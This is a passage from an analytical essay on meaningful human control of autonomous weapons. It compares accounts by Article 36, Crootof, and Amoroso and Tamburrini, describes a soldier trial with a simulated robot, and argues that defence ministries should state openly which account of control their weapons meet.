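A weapon that learned during its missions might get better at recognising local tractors, which would help with tracking reasons. But Wood's account and Sparrow's responsibility condition both count against such a weapon. Tracing would also be harder, because the person who understood the weapon last month may not understand it now.

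Engineers can resolve most of this conflict by retraining the software at base, using recordings from the weapon's sensors, and testing each new version before releasing it. None of the accounts requires a weapon to change its own software in flight.

The main drawback is delay. If an army needs about 150 missions without an unlawful strike to support a 2% limit on such strikes, it cannot repeat the whole test every week. It would have to update the software less often or rely partly on simulation. Engineers would also have to check the recordings for examples the enemy had planted to mislead them.

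### Requiring everything at once

A cautious government might demand that weapons satisfy all five accounts. If it used Sharkey's version of the first account, the demand would amount to a ban, because no autonomous weapon can meet that version.

Some useful weapons could meet Article 36's standard. The ship's gun satisfies every account if a salvo counts as one attack. The single-warhead tank munition could probably pass too if it targeted only uncrewed vehicles, because there would be no crew to surrender or be treated with contempt. Armies will probably find more uses for weapons like these, which attack only machines, as they send more uncrewed vehicles into battle, but the standard would still exclude weapons that target soldiers on foot.

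The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) warns in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* that strict conditions can backfire. She considers a commander who can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. The munition is often better for both sides, because it keeps the attackers further from danger and its accuracy reduces the force needed. Requiring full awareness of the target area and a way to abort could rule out the munition.

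This is a good objection to the conditions Sharkey's group proposed in 2014, the ones Crootof discusses. It is weaker against Article 36's standard, which an officer can meet by choosing a specific target for the munition before launch.

### A floor under the definition

Crootof leaves the definition of control open and, like UNIDIR, thinks a vague principle can be useful, because governments can agree on it first and work out its meaning through practice. The ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons works this way. Campaigners argued that it already covered antipersonnel mines, while the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not inherently unlawful.

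The vagueness needs a limit, however, and Crootof's "floor" provides one. No definition of control may weaken the law of war's existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Crootof rejects any definition that would prioritize human control even if this meant more risk to soldiers and civilians.

The floor would settle some of the disagreements between the accounts. If recommended strikes killed the wrong person ten times as often as the surrender-aware drone, the floor would rule out any definition of control that forced an army to use those strikes. Article 36's supporters would have to concede, and so would anyone who thinks respect for the enemy can justify extra deaths.

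But the floor does not help when two designs are equally safe, or when one is safer for soldiers and the other for civilians. Suppose a drone spares its own side's pilots but kills more villagers than a crewed aircraft would. Crootof's rule mentions both groups but does not specify how to weigh one against the other.

Crootof also doubts that human control would close the accountability gap. A well-informed operator could launch a thoroughly tested weapon that then did something terrible, even though nobody had acted wilfully, which international criminal law requires for a conviction. Crootof proposes "war torts" to establish the fault of states and compensate victims. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that state payments cannot make up for a loss of individual criminal responsibility, because punishing a person condemns the crime in a way that compensation does not. Their objection is strong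 when somebody deserves punishment, but if everyone acted carefully and in good faith, compensation may be all that a court can justly order.

### Letting the purpose decide

Some philosophers think designers should ask what human control is for before deciding where to put the human. If the purpose is safety, experiments can settle where the human should go. Suppose an army tests three versions of the tank munition in 1,000 trials each. The version that relies on planning alone hits 12 tractors. The version with an override and the version with compulsory approval each hit seven, but the approval version lets more tanks escape. Someone who cares only about avoiding mistakes then has no reason to insist on approval, though someone who thinks a person must decide on every attack still does.

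If the purpose of control is to assign blame fairly, a clear division of duties before launch may matter more than having someone watch a screen. An army might also add an operator to reassure the public, which requires only the appearance of control. This is a good reason to make governments state what purpose they want control to serve.

A person could control the pictures that train the software, the sensor data that reach it, the actions it can take or the places where an army uses it. An operator who can veto every strike has no control over the training pictures. If the engineers used only pictures of clean tanks, the operator may not know that the weapon has trouble identifying muddy ones.

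Most governments want safety, fair blame and respect together. They still have to decide which they should compromise when a faster weapon makes fewer mistakes but leaves no time for approval.

### Grading control by context

Amoroso and Tamburrini want to keep all three purposes and vary how much control each weapon needs. They give humans three roles. A "fail-safe actor" guards against malfunctions. An "accountability attractor" has enough control over the weapon for a court to hold them criminally responsible if its use breaks the law. A "moral agency enactor" makes sure that a human makes the decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property.

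No single arrangement seems to suit every weapon. The Dutch government suggested that commanders could exercise control while planning an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this may work for known targets, but not for targets that turn up during a mission. A rule against all autonomy would be too strict, because it would prohibit guns like Phalanx.

One proposal is to set the level of human control through rules based on what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. The strictest levels would apply by default, and states would have to agree on any exception. The levels are adapted from Sharkey's.

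| Use of the weapon | Least control allowed |
|---|---|
| Anything that states have not agreed to exempt | A person chooses the target (Level 1 or 2) |
| Targets that people chose during planning | A person confirms that nothing has changed that would make the attack unlawful (Level 3) |
| People or crewed vehicles in places with no civilians, such as deserts or the high seas | A person approves the attack after checking for anyone wounded or surrendering (Level 3) |
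| Defence against objects such as incoming shells and missiles | A person supervises and can override (Level 4) |

Learning, swarming and loitering make a weapon less predictable, so they all count in favour of stricter control. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject Level 5, in which nobody intervenes after launch, unless the area and time are so limited that the choice of target can be reliably traced to a person. If an operator fires a salvo at a specific line of tanks, for example, the attack still counts as Level 1 even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves.

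A Brimstone missile that searches a box on the map for any suitable target does not qualify. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case, but they think the missile chooses the target. They add that an early version, which could only work this way, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified so that people could select targets with a laser. By this reasoning, the tank munition on its moor would probably not qualify either, although it satisfies Wood's account and Article 36's.

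Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* accepted Level 4 as an exception for weapons with exclusively defensive functions. The version from two years later limits the exception to defence against objects. The change matters for a robot sentry on a border, which is defensive but may fire at people.

The exception for guns like Phalanx is hard to reconcile with the fail-safe role. Someone with 20 seconds to supervise a salvo can do little to prevent a malfunction, and Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that supervision becomes a formality as weapons get faster. They could answer that little can go wrong over an empty sea, but the Patriot accidents in Iraq happened where friendly aircraft were flying, so the exception should depend on the place as well as the target. Their sample rule does require a sufficiently structured setting.

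In Geneva, a single government can block a prohibition. The strict default would instead require governments to agree before anyone could use a weapon with less control, and a state that wanted an exception would have to notify the others and explain its reasons. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that exempting accepted defensive guns would reduce opposition. That might win over governments worried about their ships, but those that want long-range hunting drones would have little reason to sign.

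### A trial with soldiers

Very few studies have asked soldiers to try out a design meant to keep them in control. Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO did so with a simulated robot dog. It had cameras, heat sensors and microphones but no weapons, because the Dutch defence ministry did not envisage arming such robots.

The researchers invented a mission in which an explosion has damaged a block of flats and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team searches for victims while another secretly looks for possible attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five robots. Eight soldiers walked through the mission in virtual reality on a treadmill and returned a week later for a workshop on the values at stake.

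Several soldiers thought control was important but did not want it to increase their workload, for example by making them approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. In response, the researchers required the next design to limit communication and to make soldiers more aware of the robot's location and actions. These requirements conflict, since more information about the robot usually means more to read or listen to. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest setting more of the robot's instructions beforehand as one way to reduce the load.

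The workshop also showed that the robot's camera, only 70 centimetres above the ground, could miss people and objects that a standing soldier would see. An enemy who spotted the robot would also know that soldiers were probably nearby. The participants wanted robots that could follow prepared instructions flexibly when a mission departed from the plan, but this flexibility again conflicts with predictability.

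This early study explored one unarmed system with eight people. It is useful evidence about workload, but because it did not compare rival designs, it cannot establish which gives people more control. A stronger trial would give the same soldiers several versions of a weapon, introduce faults such as a tractor labelled as a tank, and count how many they caught with each version. The researchers propose measuring whether people feel in control, whether they have the knowledge and time to decide well, and whether the team's behaviour matches their values. All three matter because a soldier could feel fully in control and still miss every mislabelled tractor.

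Directing operators' attention to doubtful cases could reduce their workload. Philosophers who study automated decisions suggest giving users either a sign that the system is unreliable in a particular case or independent evidence that its answer is wrong. In the recommended strike, the screen could warn that two people had used the same phone, or show that the man was at his bakery when the software placed him at a fighters' meeting. But designers would have to anticipate the fault, and a screen without warnings might make operators too confident.

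In research on cars, Suryana holds that a car can respond to human reasons only if designers can identify the relevant people and quantify the reasons behind their actions. For a weapon, that could mean putting a number on how much military advantage justifies a civilian's death. The law of war does not supply that number, so the engineers would be making a moral decision that belongs to someone else.

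### Choosing when the accounts disagree

A designer can begin with features that help under some accounts and do little harm under the others, such as authenticated orders, a timer, a geofence and software that does not change in flight. The remaining choices are political. Whether a jammed weapon should continue or disarm depends on how much military success a country will give up to protect civilians. An engineer should not settle that alone, but can set out the options and test the consequences of each. The defence ministry should then make the choice and take responsibility for it.

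The ministry should also state openly which account the weapon was built to meet. For the four-warhead tank munition, it could say that control depends on limits set before launch, that nobody can recall the munition, and that no officer approves the second, third or fourth strike. Someone who requires a human decision for every attack would then know exactly where the design fails that requirement.

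Such a statement would help testers. If control depends on an operator's approval, they need to test tired operators under time pressure. If it depends on limits, they need to test the geofence, timer and sensors on local terrain. Later users could also see from the statement that adding a warhead or extending the flight could undermine the original case for the weapon.

After an accident, investigators could compare what happened with what the army had promised in the statement, which would make it harder for the army to change its defence. Without a statement, officials could point to the operator when critics complained that a machine had chosen the target, and then to the planners when it turned out that the operator had only ten seconds.

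A ministry might choose the account easiest to meet. Under Himmelreich's definition, even the patrol drone gives its commander control over "some target or none". The statement should therefore also list the accounts the weapon fails and explain why the ministry accepts those failures.

Armies will object that openness helps the enemy, and they are right about some details. A ministry could give those details to inspectors in confidence. It can admit publicly that no officer approves a weapon's strikes, and tell only the inspectors that the weapon disarms after 20 minutes of jamming.
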